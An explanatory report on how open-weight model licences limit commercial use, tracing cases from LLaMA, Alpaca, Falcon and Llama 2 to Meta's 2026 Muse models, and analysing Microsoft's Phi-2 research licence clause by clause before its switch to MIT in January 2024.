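# Licence limits on the commercial use of open-weight AI models, with Microsoft's Phi-2 as an example

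## What a model licence controls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the public can download. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer. Developers release these models under a licence, a legal text that sets out what other people may do with the files. Some licences permit almost any use. Others forbid commercial use, or require a separate and often paid agreement for it once the user reaches a certain size. Microsoft released Phi-2, a small language model, under a non-commercial research licence in December 2023. The model has carried the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, since January 2024, less than four weeks after its release.

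### Weights, downloads and permission

A downloaded model is a set of very large files of numbers, called weights. These numbers allow the model to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, a company needs separate software to run the files and takes on the security and maintenance that a hosted service would otherwise handle. The company may also give up some legal protection. Many firms that sell AI over the internet promise to compensate customers for certain legal claims, but those who run the weights themselves often have no such promise. Mistral AI, a French developer, instead requires users of its research licence to compensate Mistral AI for claims that arise from their use of the model.

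The download for an open-weight model usually leaves out the training data and the code that produced the weights. These omissions and the licence terms are two reasons why Bengio and colleagues separate open-weight models from open source AI, which anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under restrictive conditions, so most specialists do not count Llama as open source.

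Having the files is also different from having permission to use them. Someone who buys a film on disc may watch it at home but may not sell tickets to a screening, because copyright law reserves public showings to the film's owner. A public licence gives everyone this kind of permission in advance, so people do not have to ask the owner individually. It does not restrict acts that never needed permission. Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes widely used public licences for creative work, states this limit in its terms.

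It is uncertain how much of what people do with weights needs permission, because nobody wrote the numbers in the way that an author writes a book. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) said that weights do not fit squarely into copyright or European database rights. Developers tend to write their licences as contracts as well as copyright licences. Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers a family of image generators, downloading a model counts as agreeing to the terms. Mistral AI's research licence applies to a model wherever the user got the copy. A court would not necessarily hold a user to such terms.

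A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can take a file down, but copies remain on other people's disks. Permission to use the model is easier to withdraw. Black Forest Labs can end its licence at any time by giving notice, and the user must then stop using the model even though the files still work. Mistral AI can end its licence if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete every copy. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a developer who chooses one cannot withdraw permission from people who already have the model and keep to the terms.

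### Five ways to earn money with one model

Suppose a developer sells a writing app for $10 a month to 500 subscribers, which brings in $60,000 a year. The app uses an open-weight language model, running on the developer's own machines, to correct and rephrase the subscribers' drafts.

Subscriptions are the developer's obvious source of income, and subscribers never get access to the weights. The developer might also use the model to answer support emails, which brings in nothing directly but saves the cost of an assistant. If the developer charged other programmers for each request they sent to the model, the developer would be a hosting company, which runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Licences call this "model as a service". The developer could also train the model further on legal letters, which is called fine-tuning, and sell the resulting derivative model to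 law firms. Finally, the developer or any subscriber could sell a novel written with the model's help.

A licence can permit some uses of a model and forbid others. The MIT licence permits them all, granting the right to use, modify and sell copies provided that the copyright and permission notices stay with them. In *Upload 3 files*, gugarosa added this licence to Phi-2's page on Hugging Face. Apache 2.0, another common licence, is similarly permissive.

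The licence from Stability AI (2024), which makes image generators, allows free commercial use until the user's revenue passes $1 million a year. The writing app, at $60,000, is far below that limit. The app's developer would have to register with Stability AI and display the words "Powered by Stability AI". Subscribers would need no commercial permission of their own, because the commercial section doesn't cover people who receive the model inside a finished product. All of the developer's revenue counts towards the $1 million, whether or not the model helped to earn it, and so does the revenue of any company under the same majority control. If the developer also owned a printing firm that turned over $1.1 million, the app would lose its licence even if it gained no subscribers. Other licences can set much higher thresholds. Stinckwich and colleagues describe Llama-type community licences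 as requiring separate permission only from very large platforms.

Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence restricts use of the model more tightly than use of the images it produces. Users may not charge for the model or for anything fine-tuned from it, and may not make it available to end users, even for free. A business may test the model, but only outside its live systems. Users may sell the images but may not use them to train a competing model. An illustrator could therefore sell a picture made with a FLUX model, but a programmer who put the same model into a paid drawing app would breach the licence.

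Mistral AI's research licence is narrower in every respect. It limits the model, its derivatives and its outputs to research that has no direct or indirect connection with business. Employees may not use the model for their daily tasks, or for a test or proof of concept meant to lead to revenue. A company may not distribute the model or its outputs, even free of charge, so a free leaflet that the model wrote for a shop would break the terms.

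| Kind of term | Selling subscriptions to an app | Using the model inside a business | Selling access to the model | Selling a fine-tuned version | Selling work made with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold clause (Stability AI) | Yes, up to $1 million in total yearly revenue | Yes, up to the same limit | Yes, up to the same limit | Yes, up to the same limit | Yes, up to the same limit |
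| Non-commercial, judged by main purpose (Creative Commons) | No | Depends on the purpose | No | No | Not addressed |
| Non-commercial, but outputs may be sold (Black Forest Labs) | No | Testing and evaluation only | No | No | Yes, except to train a rival model |
| Research-only (Mistral AI) | No | No | No | No | No |

Where the table has a "no", the user can usually ask for a separate commercial licence. The owner of a model can release it under a public licence and still offer it on other terms, and many developers use the free version to attract users who may later pay. Black Forest Labs, for example, gives customers full commercial rights to images they buy through its own service, according to its help page *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*. It releases one downloadable model, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, under Apache 2.0, but reserves the larger 9B version for non-commercial use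 unless the user obtains a commercial licence. The paid licence also has limits. The *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* let a customer run and modify the models only to build them into the customer's application, which would suit the writing app but not a business that sold bare access to the model.

Many licences also contain use restrictions, which forbid certain purposes for commercial and non-commercial users alike. Black Forest Labs, for example, prohibits military use, surveillance and the processing of biometric data. A licence with such restrictions can still allow commercial use, so a reader has to check separately for limits on purpose and on earning money.

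### Why "non-commercial" is hard to define

*NVIDIA Prismer License* (2023), a commentary on the terms of one NVIDIA model, notes that licences commonly forbid commercial use without explaining what that covers. It adds that NVIDIA's definition of non-commercial, "for research or evaluation purposes only", may be the shortest the commentator has seen. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. A person who uses the model to make birthday cards for friends earns nothing, but is not doing research or evaluation.

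Some model developers have borrowed the Creative Commons wording, under which a use is non-commercial if it is "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that the definition includes "primarily" because no activity is wholly free of commerce. It also explains that the test depends on the use and not on the type of user, so a company may rely on the licence for a use that qualifies, and a charity may breach it. Combining the licensed material with other material does not make a commercial use non-commercial. For example, a publisher may not include an essay licensed for non-commercial use in a book it sells, however small a part of the book the essay is. By the same reasoning, the writing app would still breach the licence if the model were only one of its twenty features.

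Microsoft first released Phi-2 under a research licence that allows use only for "non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes". Use that generates any revenue falls outside the licence, whatever the amount or motive.

The licences can treat the same app very differently. Suppose a free writing app carries advertisements that bring in $50 a month against $80 in running costs. Under the Creative Commons wording, whether this is allowed depends on why the developer built the app. A hobbyist who wants to help other writers and uses the advertisements to cover some of the bill has a fair case that the main purpose is not commercial. A start-up trying to build an audience that it can charge later does not. Both would breach Microsoft's wording from the first payment, and removing the advertisements would not fix this, since a public writing app is not research. Black Forest Labs also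 rules out both apps, because it bars any "direct or indirect payment" from using the model and separately bars direct interaction with end users.

Suppose a bank's staff use a model to summarise loan files, and no customer sees it or pays for it. The words "non-revenue generating" do not obviously exclude this use, because the tool saves money but brings in no revenue. The requirement that the use be for research does exclude it. The Creative Commons wording has no research requirement, but it covers "commercial advantage" as well as payment, and faster loan decisions look like a commercial advantage. So the Creative Commons test, though it sounds softer, may well exclude a use that a ban on revenue alone would allow. Under that test, the bank could probably still use the model to write the programme for a staff charity concert, since Creative Commons does not treat everything a for-profit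 company does as commercial.

Some developers specify in the licence whether internal business use is commercial. Stability AI borrows the "primarily intended" test almost word for word, but lists a business's internal operations among its examples of commercial use. The definition matters less below $1 million in revenue, where commercial and non-commercial use are both free and differ mainly in whether the user must register. Above that limit it matters a great deal, and Stability AI's texts do not quite agree. The licence ends "any licenses granted" once revenue passes the limit, which read literally would include permission for research. But Stability AI tells visitors to its *Select a license* page that research alone stays free whatever the organisation earns.

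Longer definitions can also cause problems. An earlier version of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* defined non-commercial use as use without payment arising from the model "or its output", but a few paragraphs later allowed commercial use of outputs. In *Commercial?*, Hugging Face user MichaelBarryUK quoted the model's description, which mentioned commercial purposes and a non-commercial licence in a single sentence, and asked which it was. Black Forest Labs directed the user to the licence. Version 2.1 drops "or its output" from the definition but still forbids commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". A cautious lawyer could therefore still object to the sale of a generated image, although the company plainly means to allow such sales.

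Freedom Defined's *The non commercial provision obfuscates intent* argues that noncommercial clauses are flawed in principle, because reasonable people will disagree about what is commercial and can settle a case only by asking the owner, which a public licence was meant to make unnecessary. Creative Commons answers that a complete list of permitted uses is impossible, that a flexible principle copes better with new business models, and that there appear to be few actual conflicts over the meaning. It has some evidence. In a survey it published in 2009, 87% of creators and 85% of users found its definition essentially the same as their own or near enough, according to Creative Commons' *Defining Noncommercial report published*, though only 43% of creators chose "essentially the same". The survey concerned creative works that people put online. A photograph offers its user fewer ways to earn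 money than a model does, and people who agree on a one-sentence definition may still disagree about the bank's loan files or the $50 of advertising. Few open conflicts may also mean that careful users avoid doubtful cases, in which case the vagueness deprives the developer of users and the public of a tool without causing any dispute.

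## Research-only and capped releases, 2022 to 2023

Some developers allowed commercial use of their models from the start. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the language models GPT-J (2021) and GPT-NeoX-20B (early 2022) under Apache 2.0. Both were much smaller than GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI sold access to but never released. On 3 May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3 in size, under a non-commercial licence. The same licence covered the smaller models in the family, according to the model card in *OPT* (2022). Anyone could download the smaller models, but researchers had to request the largest one from Meta.

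### LLaMA and the leak

Meta handled LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, in much the same way in February 2023. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta approved applicants case by case, as CyberScoop reported. *LLaMA* (2023) nevertheless described the models as "released openly", and reported that the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size. OPT-175B needed a rack of expensive hardware, but a hobbyist could hope to run the smaller LLaMA models at home.

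About a week after the release, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Copies spread by torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. One person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A Meta spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers so that they could help evaluate them.

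After the leak, anyone could download LLaMA, but only the researchers Meta had approved, who had accepted its terms, had permission to use it. People who got the model from a torrent had not accepted those terms, but Meta had not granted them a licence either. Their best defence was that copyright does not protect weights, and no court had settled that question. A student experimenting at home could ignore the problem, but a company with customers and investors could not easily do so. Most businesses therefore still had no safe way to use the model.

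### How Alpaca inherited its limits

On 13 March 2023, ten days after the leak, a team at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions much better than the original. The team had paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 example instructions and answers with its model text-davinci-003, and then fine-tuned LLaMA on them for less than $100.

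Stanford CRFM announced its model in *Alpaca* (2023), which prohibited any commercial use and gave three reasons. Alpaca was built on LLaMA, which had a non-commercial licence, so the team wrote that "we necessarily inherit this decision". It was also trained on outputs from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using those outputs to develop competing models. Finally, the team had not designed adequate safety measures and did not consider Alpaca ready for general use.

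As the Stanford team described them, OpenAI's terms restricted competition with OpenAI, not commercial use in general. Those terms alone might have allowed a paid tool that sorted a dentist's appointments, but LLaMA's licence ruled it out. Stanford passed the limits on by releasing the 52,000 examples under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence and asking people to use models trained on them only for research. It published Alpaca's weights only as differences from LLaMA's, which were useless to anyone who did not already have LLaMA.

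Other models released that spring show that commercial use required both a base model and training data free of non-commercial restrictions. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, collected its training conversations from people instead of from OpenAI's models. Its LLaMA version was still non-commercial, but it released another version, built on EleutherAI's Pythia, under Apache 2.0, as the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) records. MosaicML, an American start-up, had released its own base model for commercial use, but it fine-tuned MPT-7B-Chat partly on Alpaca's data and released that version under a non-commercial licence.

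| Model (2023) | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA, non-commercial | Outputs of an OpenAI model | No |
| OpenAssistant, LLaMA version | LLaMA, non-commercial | Volunteers' conversations | No |
| OpenAssistant, Pythia version | Pythia, Apache 2.0 | Volunteers' conversations | Yes |
| MPT-7B-Chat | MPT-7B, Apache 2.0 | Several sets, including Alpaca's | No |

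### Two ways out in 2023

A developer who wanted a model free of Meta's terms could train one from scratch, because Meta's licence covered its weights but not its method, which its researchers had published. MosaicML released MPT-7B under Apache 2.0 in May 2023, after training it on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as many as Meta had used for the smallest LLaMA. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, of the University of California, Berkeley, followed Meta's method more closely with OpenLLaMA, which they also released under Apache 2.0. They trained it on RedPajama, a public collection of text that imitated LLaMA's training data. OpenLLaMA had the same internal design as LLaMA, so its weights worked with software written for LLaMA, and a business with no right to use LLaMA could use OpenLLaMA in its place.

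MosaicML put the cost of training MPT-7B from scratch at about $200,000, several hundred times what Stanford had spent on Alpaca. Few universities or small companies could pay that, so most people who modified models still started from someone else's weights and accepted their licence terms.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 under a licence adapted from Apache 2.0, with added royalty payments for commercial use (TII, 2023). According to *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users whose commercial applications of Falcon earned more than $1 million had to pay a 10 percent "authorization fee". An app with $60,000 a year in subscriptions would have owed nothing. An app that earned $3 million would have owed $200,000 or $300,000, depending on whether the fee covered the first million.

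TII dropped the royalty on 31 May, when *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced a move to Apache 2.0 "in response to global demand". The new licence also gave users rights to any patents that covered the software. Falcon 40B led Hugging Face's public ranking of language models at the time, so businesses could now get one of the best open-weight models with fewer conditions than LLaMA's. TII later moved away from Apache 2.0. Falcon 180B, released that September, allowed commercial use but required TII's permission to sell hosted access. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, came under TII's own licence, which adds a list of prohibited uses to terms based on Apache 2.0.

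### Llama 2 and the 700 million threshold

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and allowed commercial use with two conditions. A company needed a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release, and Meta could refuse that licence at its sole discretion. Users could not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.

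The threshold counted the users of every product that a company or its affiliates offered, whether or not the product used Llama. A company above the limit had no rights under the public licence until Meta granted them, so even its researchers needed permission to test the model. Only one month's user count mattered, which for Llama 2 was June 2023, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. A start-up that launched a year later and gained a billion users would therefore never exceed the limit for that model.

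The ban on improving other models affected far more people, because it had no minimum size. The developer of a writing app could use Llama 2 to correct subscribers' drafts and could fine-tune Llama 2 on legal letters, but could not use Llama 2's corrections to train a version of Falcon. The ban was broader than OpenAI's terms as Stanford had described them, because it covered any other large language model, including one a student built for a class and never sold.

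Research-only licences continued alongside capped ones, and Microsoft used them for its small models Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 later in 2023. Other developers copied Meta's conditions. Databricks, which had acquired MPT when it bought MosaicML, moved towards Meta's terms in March 2024 by releasing DBRX with the same 700 million-user threshold and a similar ban on using it to improve other models. Several Chinese developers set their own thresholds.

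Meta kept both conditions in the Llama 3 licence in April 2024. In July, it kept the threshold for Llama 3.1 but removed the ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Developers who distributed a model trained on those outputs had to start its name with "Llama". Meta also kept the threshold for Llama 3.2 and in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

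The user limit in each Llama licence depends on how many users a company had when that version was released. A company with 650 million users in June 2023 and 750 million in March 2025 could therefore use Llama 2 without asking, but would need Meta's permission for Llama 4.

### Meta's terms in late 2026

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model that outsiders could not download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include open models. Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site beside the newer models.

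Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open-weight Muse model, in August. It has 30 billion weights, can run on a home computer with one graphics card, and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, Davison reported in *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Meta said that more open-weight models would follow soon, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). When it released the larger Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether the weights would follow, Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

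On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model derived from version 1.2, which it had shipped in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. Hosting companies need a separate agreement once their gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

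Meta's threshold now affects a different group of companies. A hosting company with $25 million in revenue and a few thousand customers is far too small for the Llama clause to apply, but it needs an agreement to sell access to Muse Spark Open. Meta has also kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In late 2026, Meta's terms tighten as the models get stronger, from Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, to a limit on hosting for Muse Spark Open, to no release for Muse Wonder.

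### Why developers set limits, and what critics answered

Meta said it released OPT and LLaMA under non-commercial licences to prevent misuse. Requiring people to apply for access helps directly, because the developer knows who has the model and can refuse suspicious applicants. A ban on commercial use helps less, because people who run frauds or write malware already break the law and are unlikely to be stopped by a licence term.

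After LLaMA leaked, Meta's application process could no longer control who obtained the model. By 8 March, Guzman (2023) was covering an argument about open and closed research in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*. In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg about the danger of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They were worried by the model's "unrestrained availability", which the non-commercial licence had done nothing to reduce.

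BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM model in July 2022 under a licence that allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of harmful uses. Fraudsters would ignore that list, as they would a ban on commercial use, but a hospital could still use the model to summarise its own records.

Stanford's third reason is a better defence of the non-commercial clause. Many of the harms from an untested model come from ordinary firms that offer it to customers too soon, and such firms tend to obey licences. The clause can therefore reduce accidents, even if it does little to prevent criminal use.

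Research-only terms also protected the developer's reputation, though developers seldom gave this as a reason. In November 2022 Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, after three days of complaints that it wrote convincing nonsense. A company that releases a model only for research can say that it never offered a finished product. But permissive licences already disclaim any warranty, so a developer can refuse responsibility for a model's faults without forbidding commercial use.

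Meta never presented the Llama 2 conditions as protection against competitors, but many readers took them that way. The commentator John Gruber's headline in Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) called the terms open for everyone except "Really Large Rivals". One person who spoke to Fortune thought that Meta had done competitive research before choosing the user threshold. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because its licence discriminated between users and restricted what they could do. Meta could argue that the threshold affected only a handful of very rich companies, but the ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models applied to everyone.

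Wide use could also be worth more to Meta than exclusivity. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher argued that Meta was the clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because thousands of outsiders were improving a design that Meta owned and could build into its own products. This argument may help explain why Meta allowed commercial use two months later, but it also counts against Meta's ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, which discouraged some of that work.

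Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade users to distil Llama, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. Zuckerberg has since sided with the critics on this point. In an August 2026 essay he defended distillation and wrote that "you can learn from anything you can observe", as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

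## Phi-2's non-commercial licence, December 2023 to January 2024

Microsoft released Phi-2 on much stricter terms than Llama 2, which Meta had opened to commercial use five months earlier. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had shown the model at the company's Ignite conference in November 2023. Microsoft Research published details in a blog post, *Phi-2* (2023), on 12 December, and the licence file went up on Hugging Face the next day. For a little over three weeks, anyone could download Phi-2, but the licence did not allow them to build commercial products on it.

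### A small model with high scores

Phi-2 has 2.7 billion weights, while Llama 2 has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion. At two bytes per weight, a common format, Phi-2 takes about 5.4 gigabytes and the largest Llama 2 about 140. One ordinary graphics card can hold Phi-2, but the largest Llama 2 needs several expensive ones. Microsoft promoted Phi-2 as "small enough to run on a laptop or mobile device", according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft releases Phi-2, a small language model AI* (2023). A model's size would matter to someone running a $10-a-month writing app, because the subscriptions have to cover the cost of the machines.

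Small models were usually weak, but Microsoft's results suggested that Phi-2 was an exception. On coding tests it averaged 53.7, against 39.4 for Mistral 7B, a well-regarded model from Mistral AI, and 38.3 for the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights. In mathematics Phi-2 averaged 61.1, against 46.4 for Mistral 7B and 16.5 for the smallest Llama 2. Microsoft Research wrote that Phi-2 beat the largest Llama 2 at both coding and mathematics, but its own table shows the Llama model ahead in mathematics, at 64.1 to 61.1. Microsoft Research also acknowledged that public test questions might leak into training data, and added that Phi-2 had done similarly well on the company's private tests. These scores are from 2023, and small models have improved a great deal since.

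The post called Phi-2 "an ideal playground for researchers" and did not mention products. VentureBeat told businesses that they could not build on the model. AI Business' *Microsoft Launches Phi-2* was less clear, introducing the model as open source and then warning that any attempt at commercial gain would violate its licence. Microsoft had encouraged the confusion by describing the model on Hugging Face as "open-source" and "non-restricted".

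### The Microsoft Research License, clause by clause

Microsoft released Phi-2 under the Microsoft Research License, its general licence for research releases, instead of writing new terms. Hugging Face's *Microsoft Research License Terms* reproduces the licence in full. It groups source code, compiled code, models and data together as "Materials", and parts of it are poorly suited to a language model. A passage for Canadian users explains how to turn off automatic updates, which a file of weights does not have. The section on personal data refers to a clause about data but cites the one about models.

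Anyone who used the Materials accepted the licence terms. The central clause allowed use "solely for non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes". A use had to meet all three conditions, and the licence defined none of them. Unlike NVIDIA's shorter formula, it also did not mention evaluation. A company that wanted to try Phi-2 before asking Microsoft for commercial terms could not be sure that a trial counted as research.

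The licence let users "use and modify" source code and data, but only "use" models. It is unclear whether this ruled out fine-tuning. The difference in wording suggests that it did, since a reader normally assumes that a drafter who uses a word in one line and omits it from another does so deliberately. Microsoft also reserved every right it had not granted. However, a later section let users send "modifications of the Materials" to Microsoft, and the Materials included models. Microsoft's announcement had also recommended Phi-2 for "fine-tuning experimentation", so a researcher who fine-tuned the model in a laboratory ran little risk, because Microsoft could hardly object to a use it had suggested.

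The licence also forbade users to "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the Materials". Clauses like this usually protect compiled programs whose source code the owner keeps private. But Microsoft's announcement recommended Phi-2 for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's weights produce its answers, which researchers often describe as reverse engineering. Read literally, the licence banned one of the uses for which Microsoft had released the model. Microsoft surely did not intend this, and the clause probably did not stop any researchers.

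A further clause barred users from distributing the model. They could not "share, publish, distribute or lend" the Materials, or offer them "as a stand-alone hosted solution for others to use". This was a minor inconvenience for researchers who wanted to share the original files, because colleagues could download them from Microsoft. It was a much greater obstacle to sharing modified versions, which nobody could get anywhere else.

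Users could send modifications only to Microsoft, and were not required to do so. Anyone who did gave the company a permanent, royalty-free right to use, sell and sublicense them for any purpose. For example, a doctoral student who fine-tuned Phi-2 to mark spelling tests could not give the result to a local school, even for free, but if the student sent it to Microsoft, the company could sell it. The same terms applied to feedback about the model.

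Researchers could publish their results if the publication contained "no material or substantial portion" of the Materials. The licence had no separate terms for outputs. It covered the materials supplied with it, which did not include text that Phi-2 later generated. Unlike the licences for Mistral AI's research models and Llama 2, Microsoft's licence controlled only the purpose for which a person ran the model.

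The licence limited what a user could recover from Microsoft to direct damages of up to $5, but set no limit on what Microsoft could claim from a user. Users in the United States also agreed to spend 60 days trying to settle any dispute informally, and then to accept binding arbitration instead of going to court, without class actions.

### Applying the licence in December 2023

The developer of the writing app could not have used Phi-2 in any of the ways described earlier. Subscriptions, hosted access and sales of a version fine-tuned on legal letters would all have brought in revenue. The hosting clause also ruled out selling hosted access, and selling the fine-tuned version would have meant distributing the model. Using Phi-2 to answer support emails would not have earned money, but it was still not allowed because it is not research.

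Dropping the subscription would not have helped, and an app that ran Phi-2 on the user's phone would also have distributed the weights. A free app would have been easier to justify if the app was itself the experiment. Suppose a university linguist gave 200 volunteers a text editor that used Phi-2, to study how suggestions change the way people write. The purpose would be non-commercial research, and an editor is arguably more than a "stand-alone" hosted model. This argument would fail if the linguist left the editor online for the public after the study ended.

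The licence ruled out daily use inside a company, as with the bank that summarised its loan files. Whether it allowed corporate research is less clear. In a discussion of the terms on Hugging Face, one user took "commercial" to mean serving customers in production, which would leave a company's laboratory free to experiment. But a drug company that studies whether small models can read trial reports hopes to earn money from the answer eventually. The words "non-revenue generating" seem to refer to income from the use itself, while "non-commercial" could be broader. Microsoft's licence, unlike Mistral AI's, did not expressly rule out indirect connections with business, so the drug company could have argued that its research was allowed, but relying on that argument would have been risky.

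The licence almost certainly barred publishing a fine-tuned model, even with a research-only notice, because such a model consists of the original weights with fairly small changes. There was a better case for being allowed to publish only the changes. Many developers fine-tune a model by leaving its weights alone and training a small separate file of adjustments, which contains none of Microsoft's weights. Stanford had released Alpaca as differences from LLaMA for much the same reason. The developer of such a file would still have needed the licence's permission to "use" the model to include fine-tuning.

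Publishing a paper was the clearest example of a use the licence permitted. A researcher could report Phi-2's scores, quote some of its answers and describe a fine-tuning method, but could not release the fine-tuned model, so other researchers had to repeat the training to check the results.

Selling fiction written with Phi-2 is harder to classify, because the licence restricted use of the model and did not apply to the text it generated. Writing a novel for sale is not research, so the author would have breached the licence by running the model, whatever happened to the text afterwards. But if a researcher had generated 300 short stories to study how the model handles plot, and a publisher had later offered to print the best of them, Microsoft would have had to show that the original use was commercial to establish a breach.

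### The questions on Hugging Face

Users soon began to ask about the licence in the public discussion area of Phi-2's Hugging Face page. One pointed out that Nadella had promised an open source model, and asked for a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. In the thread *Q*, the user aigclab quoted Microsoft's "open-source" and "non-restricted" description and asked whether the licence was open source. One reply called it "a permissive non-commercial one", and another said it ruled out both fine-tuning and redistribution. Some users thought they could not fine-tune the model, and regretted this because volunteers had already built popular versions of Mistral's model.

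In the post *Request to make Phi 2 available for Commercial Use*, RonanMcGovern called Phi-2 the strongest tiny model at the time and argued that a commercial licence would put Microsoft at the front of the developer community, beside Llama 2 and Mistral.

llmware, which makes small models for business use, had fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 to answer questions using text supplied with each question. In *finetuning + publishing on HF permitted?*, doberst asked Microsoft on llmware's behalf whether posting these versions on Hugging Face would count as "distribution".

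Other users answered first, and they disagreed. One thought that uploading a model was distribution, however good the intentions. Another replied that the word was subjective, and that posting a model on Hugging Face was "sharing for research purposes", as Microsoft had wanted. But the licence forbade users to "share" the Materials as well as to distribute them. Another suggestion was to upload the model with a research-only notice and a copy of Microsoft's licence, and wait to see whether Microsoft asked Hugging Face to remove it. Some people had already shared their versions.

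SkunkworksAI's *Commit History* (2023) shows that the group also uploaded a copy of the original Phi-2 on 13 December, the day Microsoft added its licence file. The copy included the research licence, which prohibited such copies.

llmware then reported that it had received no direct response, and allowed that Microsoft might find it hard to approve such things in advance. It had posted both models with the licence attached and an instruction, in bold, that they were for research only, and it offered to correct anything to which Microsoft objected. Microsoft's silence did not amount to permission, and the text of the licence was against llmware. But llmware had stated its purpose openly and had asked before it acted, so Microsoft had little reason to pursue it.

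Microsoft posted in the thread only once, after it had changed the licence. Gustavo, writing for the company, said that the model was now under the MIT licence and closed the discussion. He posted the same message under RonanMcGovern's request and aigclab's question. The question of whether llmware's upload had breached the earlier licence was never answered.

### The switch to MIT

Microsoft's *Commit History* (2023), the record of changes to Phi-2's licence file, shows that gugarosa replaced the 71-line research licence with the 22-line MIT licence on 5 January 2024. The same update changed the licence label at the top of Phi-2's page and added a file of notices for flash-attention, outside code with its own permissive licence. The weights did not change, so businesses could now use the same model that the research licence had barred them from using commercially.

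The next day, 6 January, Willison (2024) wrote in *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT* that the model had become "significantly more interesting". The Decoder added a note about the new licence the same day to *Microsoft's mini LLM Phi-2 is now open source* (2023), an article it had been updating since November.

| Use of Phi-2 | Microsoft Research License | MIT licence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid writing app | No | Yes |
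| Free public app | No, unless the app is itself a research study | Yes |
| Tool for a company's daily work | No | Yes |
| Experiments in a company's laboratory | Arguable | Yes |
| Selling hosted access | No | Yes |
| Publishing a fine-tuned version | No, though publishing only the changes is arguable | Yes |
| Research paper | Yes, without the model itself | Yes |

The MIT licence covers "software and associated documentation files", and model weights are not obviously either. One of the users who answered aigclab had argued that a model is not software. Microsoft removed most of the doubt by stating on the model's page that "the model is licensed under the MIT license". Anyone who relies on that statement has a strong answer if Microsoft objects.

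The MIT licence allowed developers to use Phi-2 in a product, but the model was still not suitable for one as released. On its *Phi-2* page, Microsoft still warns that it has not tested the model for production use, and it puts "direct adoption for production tasks without evaluation" outside the project's scope. Phi-2 was never fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it tends to add irrelevant text after its first answer. It can also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps three or four pages. The developer of the writing app would have needed to fine-tune it and check the results, and would have carried the risk alone. The MIT licence excludes all liability, so the developer could not have recovered even the $5 in damages that the earlier licence allowed.

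### No stated reason

Microsoft has not explained why it changed the licence. The message attached to the change reads only "Upload 3 files", and Gustavo gave no reasons in the discussions. In 2024, Stanford researchers asked developers how they decide whether to release a model. Microsoft pointed to Phi-2's licence file, but Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft* (2024) gave this answer no credit because the file does not describe how Microsoft decided to release the model.

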